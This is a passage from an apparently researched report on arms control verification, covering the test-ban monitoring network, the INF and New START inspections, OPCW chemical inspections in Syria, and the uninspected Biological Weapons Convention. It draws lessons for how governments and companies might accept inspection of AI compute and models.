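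*The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), written by an Italian member of the group, describes the work. Each station would routinely send a short summary of every signal, with its time, strength and frequency, and would supply the full recording only on request. The group ran three global trials, starting in 1984, 1991 and 1995, mostly using natural earthquakes. In the first two, experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the results. Soviet and American scientists could both work on the shared data, so neither had to rely on the other's analysis.

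The negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the UN adopted in 1996, drew heavily on these trials, according to *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna's history of a Norwegian seismology institute. Ringdal was the group's scientific secretary throughout its 20 years, so he is not a neutral judge, but the treaty's monitoring system clearly resembles the one the group tested.

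The system will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries when it is complete, according to the *International Monitoring System Map* from the CTBTO, the organisation in Vienna that runs the network. The stations pick up tremors, sound waves in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. In February 2026, 307 of the 337 facilities were operating, according to a *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026). The stations can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more anywhere in the world, and they detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests from 2006 to 2017. The CTBTO supplies the data, but member states decide whether an event was a violation.

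The treaty also provides for on-site inspections, but only once it enters into force. It cannot do so until 44 named states ratify it, and nine have not. This mattered in February 2026, when Floyd responded to reports of a possible test in the hundreds of tonnes on 22 June 2020. He said the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time, but an explosion of that size could be too small for the network to detect. Inspectors might find evidence at the site, but nobody has the right to send them until the treaty is in force.

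### Agreements that relied on satellites

The two powers made their first agreements on long-range missiles in 1972, still without inspectors. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against missiles, and the SALT I agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Each government checked on the other with satellites and other national technical means.

Both agreements included a non-interference clause, which barred each side from obstructing the other's national technical means, and both banned deliberate concealment that would impede verification. Twelve years earlier, the Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the resulting quarrel had ruined a summit at which leaders might have agreed on a test ban. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the new clauses in effect legalised spying from space. Only the two-party treaties in their database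 contain such clauses.

The SALT I negotiators chose to limit missile launchers because satellites could count them. A missile silo is large and stays in one place. Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried or how many spare missiles were in a warehouse, so they were of little use for checking a treaty that limited warheads or banned a type of missile altogether.

### The INF Treaty

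In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each government agreed to let the other's inspectors into its missile bases to verify compliance.

Each side declared how many missiles and launchers it had, where they were and their dimensions, and updated the figures every six months. The treaty took effect in June 1988, and inspectors spent the summer checking the initial figures at the declared sites. By mid-1991 they had watched the two countries eliminate 2,692 missiles.

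Each side could also make short-notice visits, 20 a year at first and 10 a year by the end. A team gave at least 16 hours' notice before landing but named the site only after it arrived. The host then had nine hours to get the team there. Teams could visit declared sites, including bases that had closed, but had no right to search other places where they suspected a hidden missile.

The Soviet plant at Votkinsk needed constant attention because it had assembled the SS-20, the main Soviet missile covered by the ban, and went on making the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a very similar first stage. For 13 years, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the plant and checked what came out. Soviet inspectors did the same at the Hercules plant in Utah, which had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II.

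At Votkinsk the inspectors measured vehicles leaving the factory and could look inside any large enough to hold an SS-20 stage. They could also X-ray part of a missile in its canister to check its dimensions, and have a few canisters opened each year. They could not enter the factory, but these checks let them be fairly sure that no SS-20 was leaving it. The checks did not cover missiles built elsewhere or hidden before the treaty.

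### The missile that ended the treaty

The INF inspections ended on schedule in 2001, but the treaty's ban remained. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a prohibited range, which it later identified as the 9M729. By the American account, Russia first tested the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for weapons meant for ships or aircraft. It then fired the same missile over less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each test might have passed as legal on its own, but together they showed that Russia had a mobile missile with a prohibited range.

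Russia replied that the 9M729 missile could fly only 480 kilometres, and accused the United States of breaking the treaty with missile-defence launchers in Romania that could also fire cruise missiles. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's canister and launcher to foreign officers. American officials dismissed the display because observers cannot tell from a parked missile how far it can fly. The treaty's joint commission could not resolve the dispute, and the United States withdrew in August 2019.

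Baker found no known major failure of the INF system and cites Russia's development of a banned missile as a violation that verification detected. This is fair if verification includes national intelligence, but the inspectors had left long before. Intelligence agencies could not publish all their evidence, so other governments had to take much of the case on trust. Washington spent five years trying to bring Russia back into compliance. In that time, American officials said, Russia went from testing the missile to deploying it. Withdrawal then made it legal for both countries to build such missiles.

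### New START

Inspections of long-range weapons began under the START I treaty of 1991. Its successor, New START, took effect in February 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

The two governments exchanged lists of their weapons, including the number of warheads on each deployed missile. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, so inspectors could check it against the list. Americans no longer lived at the Votkinsk plant, but Russia gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left, which helped American satellites follow it.

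Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. Ten were at bases with deployed weapons, where the inspectors could choose one missile and count its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the number remained clear. The host could not know in advance which missile the inspectors would choose, as with the IAEA's random checks on containers.

The other eight visits were to sites that held only non-deployed weapons. Bombers were an exception to the careful counting. Each bomber counted as one warhead, although it could carry 16 to 20, because both countries normally kept bomber weapons in storage, where the treaty did not limit or track them.

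The visits stopped in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia barred American inspectors from its bases, saying the United States was obstructing Russian inspections, according to SpaceWar, a defence news site. In February 2023 Russia suspended the treaty.

In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's numerical limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea but apparently never replied to the offer, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The analyst Nikolai Sokov thought such an arrangement would be largely symbolic without inspections (Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement, ending nearly half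 a century of such treaties (Good Authority's *Good to Know*). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* mentions reports that the two governments had agreed to keep talking and to develop a successor. Even if they do, cuts at the American agencies responsible for verification would make verifying it harder.

### When one rival may be ahead

The United States and China may not accept each other's inspectors at their AI data centres. Daley considers an agreement under which both would declare every training run above a compute threshold, and thinks it might work if neither expected a small lead to last. A government that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to let its rival inspect its data centres.

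The test-ban talks suggest that the weaker side may also refuse inspections. In 1963 the United States was ahead and demanded inspections, while Khrushchev feared they would expose Soviet weakness. A country that trails in AI might likewise want to hide from its rival how few chips it has.

By 1987 each side had thousands of nuclear weapons, so a few hidden missiles would not have decided a war. Inspectors also learned little about how to build better missiles by counting the other side's. Neither condition clearly holds for AI. A single undeclared training run might matter a great deal, and an inspector who examined a declared one could learn methods that would help a rival catch up. Rivals are therefore more likely to accept inspectors who count chips than inspectors who study how a model was trained.

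Rival governments could also start by inspecting less sensitive AI technology. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Daley proposes that engineers test monitoring methods before governments settle their positions, much as the Group of Scientific Experts did, but in short cycles, because AI is changing too fast for another 20-year project.

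## Chemical and biological weapons: one treaty with industry inspectors, one without

American and Soviet inspectors dealt with missiles, which only governments own. Chemicals and microbes mostly belong to private companies, which use them to make plastics, pesticides, medicines and beer. Two treaties forbid governments to make weapons from them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, inspectors from the OPCW in The Hague visit about 200 industrial sites a year, most of which have never had anything to do with weapons.

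### The lists of chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans making, keeping or using any toxic chemical to poison people. Waterworks use chlorine by the tonne, and it becomes a chemical weapon only when somebody puts it in a bomb. In February 2026, five European governments announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a frog toxin. The toxin is not on any of the treaty's lists, but the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) explains that using any toxic chemical to kill makes it a chemical weapon.

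Inspectors cannot investigate the purpose of every chemical in every factory. The negotiators therefore drew up three lists of chemicals, called schedules, and set quantities above which companies must declare their work and inspectors may visit. A fourth group covers much of the remaining industry.

| Group | Example | Declare above (per year) | Inspectors may visit above | Visits in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
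| Schedule 1: warfare agents with almost no other use | Sarin, a nerve agent | 100 grams | Any declared facility | 11 |
| Schedule 2: weapon ingredients with modest commercial uses | Thiodiglycol, for ink or mustard gas | 1 tonne (less for the most toxic) | 10 tonnes (less for the most toxic) | 49 |
| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry uses in bulk | Phosgene, for plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 10 |
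| Other organic chemicals | Many pesticides, solvents and drugs | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 130 |

A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing gas masks. The ordinary plants in the bottom row matter because equipment that makes a pesticide can often make a nerve agent. The declaration limit is lower for chemicals containing phosphorus or fluorine because sarin contains both.

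### A visit to a chemical plant

Each member state has a national authority, usually a government office, which collects companies' figures every year and sends the country's declaration to the OPCW in The Hague. A company that hides its production breaks its own country's law, and its government has to prosecute it.

The OPCW gives a Schedule 2 plant at least 48 hours' notice and a Schedule 3 or other plant 120 hours. Inspectors attend a briefing, tour the site, compare production records with the plant's declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. They can stay up to four days at a Schedule 2 plant but normally only one at the others. Indian Chemical News reported that regulators and company staff recently rehearsed these steps in Kuala Lumpur, at the first such in-person training since 2022.

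Inspectors sometimes take samples, which could reveal a company's formulas. To protect this information, the OPCW uses a portable instrument that can run in a "blinded" mode. Its software compares the sample with a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty and displays only the matches. Inspectors can find out whether a tank contains a nerve agent without learning what else is in it. Under managed access, a plant can also keep inspectors out of an area if its staff can answer their questions another way.

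Secrets could also leak from the OPCW's own files. Inspectors sign secrecy agreements, and a Confidentiality Commission hears disputes over breaches. In the OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025), the deputy director-general called these rules essential because the inspections are so intrusive. Hackers are probably a greater danger than careless inspectors. In the months before March 2026, the organisation blocked more than 17,000 suspect emails and an advanced malware campaign.

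Most of the industry is rarely inspected. Roughly 4,000 plants are in the bottom row of the table, so at 130 visits a year the average plant is inspected about once every 30 years. A company could easily make something illegal between visits. Schedule 2 plants are inspected far more often per plant, which is sensible, but a government that wanted to make nerve agent secretly might well choose an ordinary pesticide plant.

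Before the pandemic the OPCW made 241 industry inspections a year, and India's *Agenda Item 13* (2025) urged it to return to that number. The members approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, and set the 2026 budget at €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification (OPCW, 2025). In March the director-general warned that travel costs and insecurity might prevent even 210 inspections. The organisation has about 100 inspectors, and staff must leave after seven years, a rule that Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a steady loss of expertise.

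### Why the chemical industry supported the treaty

Companies helped to write these rules. In the 1980s the Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented the large American producers, and its counterparts in Europe and Japan advised the negotiators. Firms also let governments hold trial inspections in working plants, where they could see which questions gave away secrets.

The chemical industry needed to repair its reputation. Chemical companies had made the poison gas of the First World War, and in the 1980s West German firms had supplied equipment to weapons plants in Iraq and Libya. Many companies had sold dual-use chemicals in good faith and wanted clear rules on what they could sell and to whom.

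They also stood to lose money if their governments stayed out. The treaty restricts trade with countries that have not joined, and from 2000 it banned trade with them in Schedule 2 chemicals. The American association estimated that this could put $600 million a year in exports at risk. Its lobbying helped supporters win a difficult vote in the US Senate, which approved the treaty by 74 to 26 in April 1997, five days before it took effect.

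Opponents in the Senate had warned that foreign inspectors would steal trade secrets and enter private property without a warrant. In 1998 Congress partly addressed these objections with a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. The American companies that owned the secrets had accepted the inspection system without this law, and were less worried about inspectors than the senators who spoke on their behalf. The law weakened the system because other governments can cite it if they want exemptions of their own.

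### The challenge inspection nobody has requested

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not. Inspectors can arrive in the country as little as 12 hours after its government receives notice, and Wasil and colleagues point out that the government has no right to refuse them. Under the treaty's "red light" rule, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council, or 31 states, vote to stop it within 12 hours.

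Within 12 hours of the team's arrival in the country, the host must start recording the vehicles that leave the site, and within 36 hours it must bring the team there. The two sides then negotiate the boundary of the area and the terms of managed access. The host may wait up to 108 hours after the team's arrival before letting it in. Including the notice period, a government could have five days to clean a laboratory, though moving tonnes of chemicals through the monitored exits would be much harder. The inspection lasts up to 84 hours, and the Executive Council then considers the report.

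No government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Accusing another state is a serious diplomatic step, and the accuser has to supply information that may expose its spies. If the inspectors find nothing, the suspect can claim innocence, even if it has moved the evidence. It can also demand an inspection in return. The first request will look more hostile the longer the right goes unused.

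Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that governments do not request challenge inspections when a great power protects the suspect. This is plausible for Syria under Bashar al-Assad, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Russia would have needed 30 other votes to block an inspection there. But Russia could have used its Security Council veto to prevent any punishment, which left the accusers with little to gain.

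Governments often prefer to act alone. In 2025 the United States accused Sudan's government of using chemical weapons in the country's civil war and imposed sanctions, without demanding an inspection. In March 2026 the OPCW's director-general called the allegations a serious concern, but said he had received no sufficiently substantiated request for further work and had no authority to act on his own initiative. Ukraine took the milder step of asking the OPCW for technical assistance. OPCW experts confirmed that battlefield samples contained CS, a tear gas that the treaty forbids in warfare, but they had no mandate to establish who had used it.

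### Syria disarms and keeps some weapons

In August 2013 rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, and killed an estimated 1,400 people. The United States threatened to bomb Syria. To avert the attack, Russia and the United States agreed that Syria would join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its arsenal, and the Security Council made the agreement binding. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. It said it had chemical weapons at 26 locations, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

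By June 2014, in the middle of a civil war, ships had carried Syria's declared chemicals out of the country. An American vessel neutralised the most dangerous of them at sea, and plants in several countries disposed of the rest. It was one of the largest disarmament operations any inspectorate has supervised. But from 2014 onwards the OPCW could not confirm that Syria's declaration was complete. Its staff listed 26 unresolved issues, some involving large quantities of chemical warfare agents, and had resolved only seven by March 2026.

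The attacks also continued. In April 2014 the OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission to investigate reports that helicopters were dropping barrels of chlorine. The mission interviewed witnesses and tested samples. It confirmed that chlorine and, later, sarin had been used, but its mandate did not allow it to identify the attackers.

In 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, created a joint UN and OPCW team to answer that question. The team blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and Islamic State for two mustard gas attacks. In October 2017 it also blamed the government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun that April. Russia objected that the investigators had not visited the town and that others had collected the samples. But the investigators also had evidence from samples of a sarin ingredient that OPCW inspectors had kept from the stocks Syria gave up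 in 2014. Impurities in the Khan Shaykhun sarin matched those in the OPCW's samples.

Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate on 24 October 2017, two days before the team published that finding, and blocked two more attempts at renewal in November. The mandate then ended, as the North Korea panel's mandate did in 2024.

This time the other governments could turn to the OPCW's full membership, where decisions need two-thirds of the votes cast. Britain and its allies called a special session in June 2018, and the members voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW's staff identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. Russia argued that only the Security Council had that power. The new Investigation and Identification Team works to a standard of "reasonable grounds" to believe, which is lower than a criminal court's. By January 2026 it had reported on seven attacks, blaming Syrian government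 forces for six and Islamic State for one.

In 2021 OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had punished a member this way. Reuters' *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) describes the penalty as largely symbolic. China still complains about deciding matters by vote. At a meeting in The Hague in November 2025, a senior Chinese diplomat said that geopolitics was undermining the OPCW's tradition of consensus (China Daily, 2025). But requiring consensus would have given Russia the same veto in the OPCW that it already had in the UN Security Council, and nobody would have investigated who carried out the attacks.

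### What inspectors found after Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and Israel bombed several suspected weapons sites soon afterwards. The new government under Ahmed al-Sharaa invited the inspectors in. They began visiting sites in March 2025, returned to Damascus permanently that October and interviewed people who had worked in the weapons programme. In January 2026 officials handed over 34 boxes containing more than 50,000 pages of documents.

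A cooperative government can still lose evidence. In August 2025 former weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Inspectors asked the Syrian authorities not to move the cylinders until it was safe to visit. When the team arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Officials first said they did not know where the cylinders were. The next day they said that somebody had taken them away on 24 December and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard. The inspectors found pieces there that might have come from the cylinders, and Syria opened an investigation.

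The war with Iran then forced the OPCW to evacuate its team on 17 March. Inspectors returned in May and found dozens of undeclared munitions. Some were rockets of the type that struck Ghouta, according to UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Others were bombs matching those dropped on Khan Shaykhun, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. Syria arrested 18 suspects. Russia's delegate told the Security Council that the OPCW was assigning blame too quickly and had "long ago compromised itself".

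In July the OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's vote. In August inspectors watched the destruction of 42 empty aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions whose destruction they had verified in Syria since 2014. By then Syria had found another production plant and a previously unknown ingredient for nerve agents, according to The Algemeiner's *Syria Begins Destroying Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026), written for the Syrian state news agency, reports that a first missile was destroyed in November.

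The OPCW thinks more than 100 locations may have been involved in the programme, and by March it had visited only 20. In an interview quoted in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026), Syria's ambassador to the organisation, Mohamad Katoub, said he did not expect there ever to be a completely accurate declaration, partly because of the Israeli air strikes.

The inspectors noticed gaps in Syria's declaration early, maintained for 12 years that it was incomplete, and refused to certify the country as disarmed. They removed most of its chemical weapons but could not find the rest while the government was hiding them, and Assad's forces killed people with sarin from a programme that had officially ended.

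### A biological treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and has nearly 190 members. A four-person support unit in Geneva helps them run it. Members can exchange annual forms about their laboratories, but nobody checks these, and many governments do not send them. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto an investigation. Yang writes in *Biological Inspections in Iraq* that states went so long without using this procedure partly because they expected a veto. Russia first tried it in 2022 with allegations about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council rejected its request.

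Negotiators left inspections out of the treaty because Moscow had always refused them and because Western governments thought germs made poor weapons. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union, which had helped to write the treaty, then expanded its programme in secret. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that supposedly made vaccines and other civilian products.

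In 1979 anthrax killed 64 people near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Other governments had no right to inspect the site and could only argue about the cause. The first inside account of the Soviet biological weapons programme came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted the existence of the programme, which had lasted for nearly 20 years despite a treaty that banned it.

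### Visits to institutes and drug companies

Pasechnik's revelations led to a trial of reciprocal inspections. In January 1991 American and British experts toured four Biopreparat institutes. They saw equipment for testing germs as aerosols and a chamber apparently built for explosions. Their hosts said both were for defence. At Vector, an institute in Siberia, an employee told the British scientist David Kelly that staff there worked with the smallpox virus, which was supposed to exist only in two other laboratories. The employee's superiors cut the conversation short. Soviet experts toured American military sites that December.

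In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed that each could visit the others' non-military biological sites at any time, take samples and interview staff. Visits to military sites were to follow. American and British teams visited more Russian institutes in 1993 and early 1994. Russian teams then visited sites in the United States and Britain, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer.

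Pfizer had volunteered only to do its government a favour, but it had to open its plants to officials from Russia, which had just admitted to making biological weapons. One of the plants, in Indiana, stood on a site where the US Army had planned to produce anthrax during the Second World War, which gave the Russians a reason to ask awkward questions about the plant's present work. The experience made American drug companies wary of international inspections.

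The visits stopped after 1994 because the governments could not agree on rules for military sites. Russia wanted equal access to American and British facilities, including some in other countries, and refused to open its own main military laboratories. The talks faded by 1996. Foreign inspectors have never visited the three laboratories at the centre of the Soviet army's programme. Reciprocity had worked for missiles, where both countries had similar bases, but it worked badly here because Russia had a large hidden programme and the United States mainly had companies with trade secrets.

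### The protocol of 2001

Meanwhile, the members of the Biological Weapons Convention had been trying to add inspections to it. Experts examined 21 possible measures, from satellite surveillance to sampling, and negotiations on a protocol began in 1995. By 2001 the chairman had a draft of about 200 pages, under which members would declare their biodefence programmes, vaccine factories and most secure laboratories. A new organisation would make a limited number of random visits, ask for clarification when a declaration looked wrong, and investigate suspected breaches.

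The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. It argued that the protocol would not catch cheats, because a country could hide a weapons programme in a small, undeclared building or clean the equipment before a visit. It said inspectors could expose American defences against germ attacks and the secrets of American drug and biotechnology companies. American officials also feared that other countries would use the protocol to attack export controls. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiations.

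The argument about detection was strong. Iraq had fooled inspectors inside its germ factory, even though they had far wider powers than the protocol offered. Yang, a Chinese microbiologist who served as an inspector in Iraq in 1998, says that colleagues who had never worked in a laboratory became suspicious when they found mislabelled vials in a freezer, while those with experience knew such mistakes were common. Inspectors of biology could therefore miss real weapons and also accuse innocent scientists.

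Supporters of the protocol replied that no verification system catches everyone. They argued that visits would force a cheat to work in secret buildings with fewer people, and that a government using a large civilian complex as cover would risk questions. They also pointed out that the draft let the host decide how much to show during a random visit. The United States had asked for many of these limits and then complained that the inspections were weak.

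Secrecy about defence was probably at least as important as secrecy about drugs. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that American agencies had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and assembled a small germ factory from commercial parts, to see how easily others could do it. Officials considered this work legal, but inspectors might have disagreed, and other governments would certainly have asked about it.

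Drug companies had particular reasons to object. Their lobby in Washington would accept investigations of suspected breaches but opposed random visits. A biotechnology company's most valuable possession may be a microbe that it has spent years improving, and a visitor who left with a few cells could grow more. The companies also feared that a visit alone would link their names to germ warfare. In Iraq, Yang found university scientists happy to discuss their research, while factory owners complained that the inspectors were holding up production of milk and fruit juice.

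### The talks in 2026

After 2001 the members spent two decades discussing subjects such as laboratory security and codes of conduct. In 2022 they set up a working group on seven topics, one of which is compliance and verification. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a daily report from the negotiations, lists the group's officers and tasks.

The group has to finish its work in December 2026. Delegates worked mostly in small closed meetings during its second-to-last session and were still revising the draft report when the session ended on 21 August. The seventh revision came out six days later, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The group can only recommend measures, so members would still have to negotiate any inspection system even after a successful report.

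The American position shifted somewhat in September 2025, when President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. Such software might spot suspicious purchases or research papers, but inspectors would still need permission to enter suspected facilities.

### What would make AI companies accept inspectors?

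In 2001, governments feared biological weapons at least as much as chemical weapons, yet they agreed to far less inspection of biology. The two conventions therefore give little support to Wasil and colleagues, who expect governments to accept more openness about AI the more dangerous they believe it to be.

Corporate attitudes do not explain the difference either, because some companies fall under both treaties. Drug manufacturers make large quantities of organic chemicals, and the OPCW inspects their chemical plants, yet the same industry resisted random visits to its biological plants. The two kinds of plant differ in what an inspector could learn or carry away. The blinded instrument used at a chemical plant can test for a list of forbidden substances and hide everything else, whereas the microbe that inspectors need to examine at a biological plant may be the company's most valuable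 secret.

An AI model is closer to the microbe, since anyone who copies its files has the product. Companies will probably resist inspectors who want to handle these files, and more readily accept a test that reveals only whether they followed a specific rule. That rule would need to be as definite as the OPCW's list of chemicals. AI companies could help design the test, as chemical companies did when they opened their plants for trial inspections.

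Protecting companies' secrets may not be enough to win their support without a commercial reason to cooperate. Chemical companies stood to lose exports if their governments stayed outside the treaty, while drug companies stood to lose almost nothing if the protocol failed. An AI agreement that restricted sales of chips or AI services to non-members could give companies a similar reason to support it, but only if enough large markets joined. American chemical companies feared exclusion in 1997 because most of their foreign customers would soon be in member countries.

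## What the cases have in common and where they differ

International inspectors check chemical plants but not biological laboratories, and inspection arrangements also differ in many other ways. This section compares them on the five questions.

| Body or treaty | Who looks? | At what? | Who judges? | How soon did anyone find a breach? | What happened next? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel on North Korea | Eight experts, from outside the country | Trade, shipping and bank records, satellite images | The panel by consensus, then a committee of 15 states | Often after years; one listed bank used SWIFT for four | Banks lost SWIFT access, the committee rarely acted, Russia ended the panel |
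| Monitoring Team on North Korea | Eleven governments | Similar records, plus their own intelligence | The same governments | It mostly reports continuing breaches | Members and the EU imposed sanctions |
| UNSCOM and UNMOVIC in Iraq | UN inspectors, many on loan from governments before 1999 | Any site | The inspectors, then the Security Council | Four years for the germ factory | Iraq destroyed weapons under supervision; the United States later invaded |
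| IAEA | International staff | Declared nuclear material, and more under the Additional Protocol | A board of 35 states, then the Security Council | Within months in North Korea; only after a war in Iraq | North Korea refused access and faced no sanctions at the time |
| INF and New START | The rival's officials | Declared missile sites | Each government, with a joint commission for disputes | Before Russia deployed its banned missile, through intelligence | The United States left the INF Treaty |
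| CTBTO | A network of about 300 stations | Tremors, sounds and radioactive traces | Member states | It detected all six North Korean tests | No site visits, because the treaty is not in force |
| OPCW | International staff | Declared chemicals and plants; any site on challenge | A council of 41 states, then all members | Within about a year in Syria | Syria lost its vote but kept hidden weapons |
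| Biological Weapons Convention | Nobody | Voluntary forms | Each state, or the Security Council on request | 14 years after the treaty took effect, from a defector | Russia admitted the programme but kept its military laboratories closed |

Early discovery did not guarantee a good outcome. Inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration within months but could not stop its weapons programme. Iraq deceived inspectors about Al Hakam for four years, but then had to demolish the plant.

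### The Uppsala database

Eight rows are too few for statistical analysis. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes a much larger collection at Uppsala University in Sweden, which covers arms control agreements made since 1817. In April 2026 more than 20 teams spent two days analysing the data online, according to the centre's *AMC Data* page, and several published short reports.

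Most arms control agreements do not provide for inspection. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 agreements into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, somebody verifies compliance. At the lower levels, states report on themselves, can only raise concerns with each other, or have no oversight at all. The group with no oversight is the largest, with nearly 40 per cent of the agreements.

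The same team counted 17 new agreements with verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, and concluded that verified compliance has been dying for 30 years. That conclusion is too gloomy about existing inspectorates. The OPCW began work only in 1997, and most states have since accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol. But governments have largely stopped creating new verification systems and have let some old ones lapse.

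*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) identifies 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the same 99 to 33 agreements. A treaty can contain several mechanisms, such as different types of inspection, so detailed treaties weigh heavily in the totals.

Of the 61 mechanisms in two-party treaties, 58 have the parties inspect each other. Of the 38 mechanisms in treaties with more members, 26 per cent use a body that the treaty created, such as the OPCW under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and 21 per cent use an existing body. Even in these larger treaties, states do the checking themselves slightly more often than institutions do, in 53 per cent of mechanisms.

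States inspecting each other tend to examine particular items closely, as the Americans did with missile canisters at Votkinsk, while institutions more often have access to whole areas. Institutions also use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, at eight or nine times the rate of states.

Institutions account for only 21 per cent of all the mechanisms but for 9 of the 13 challenge verifications. Chennery and colleagues infer that an institution's credibility matters most when relations are hostile. This is plausible, but the data cover only formal rights, which have rarely been used. No state has requested a challenge inspection from the OPCW. The IAEA's equivalent has come up twice, according to *Compliance and Enforcement* (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2019), when Romania invited one in 1992 and when North Korea refused one in 1993. Negotiators evidently prefer to give challenge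 verification to an institution, but there is almost no record of how well institutions do it when the host objects.

### A score for verification

Another team asked whether governments write stronger checks for more dangerous weapons. Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, gave the 31 agreements a Composite Verification Intensity Score between 0 and 100. It combines six variables:

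- the number of verification mechanisms (weight 2.0)
- how deep the inspectors' access goes (2.0)
- whether inspections happen automatically or a party can delay or refuse them (1.5)
- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover (1.5)
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties (a lower weight)
- provisions on national technical means (a lower weight)

The team gave the last two less weight because it regarded them as institutional background that does not itself verify anything. These are some of the results:

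| Agreement | Subject | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I | Long-range nuclear weapons | 58.69 |
| New START | Long-range nuclear weapons | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | Intermediate-range missiles | 53.74 |
| 2015 Iran deal | Uranium enrichment and related work | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | Observation flights over members' territory | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Germ and toxin weapons | 18.82 |
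| Antarctic Treaty | Military activity in Antarctica | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | Nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | 13.82 |

On average, treaties on high-risk weapons score 13.97 points more than those on low-risk ones, so danger seems to make some difference, but there are large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention covers weapons that could kill enormous numbers of people, yet it scores about half as much as Open Skies, which limits no weapons. Miars and colleagues conclude that the politics of each negotiation explain these exceptions better than the danger of the weapons. They think the treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union score highest because both governments had the same reasons to demand strict checks and the same ability to insist on them.

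The biological treaty supports the general conclusion, since first Moscow and later Washington refused inspections. Equality between the parties explains strict inspections less well. The Iran deal has the fourth-highest score, although only Iran had to admit inspectors. Iran agreed because it wanted relief from sanctions, so an unequal bargain can also produce a strict system. None of the six variables measures politics, so the team's explanation is a reading of history that the score has not tested.

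There are other reasons to treat the numbers with caution. The team produced them for a two-day research sprint and chose the weights itself, although its online tool lets users change them. It gave little weight to independence, which favors the American and Soviet treaties, whose inspectors worked for the parties. The team's finding that treaties with many members have weaker verification may therefore be partly due to the weights.

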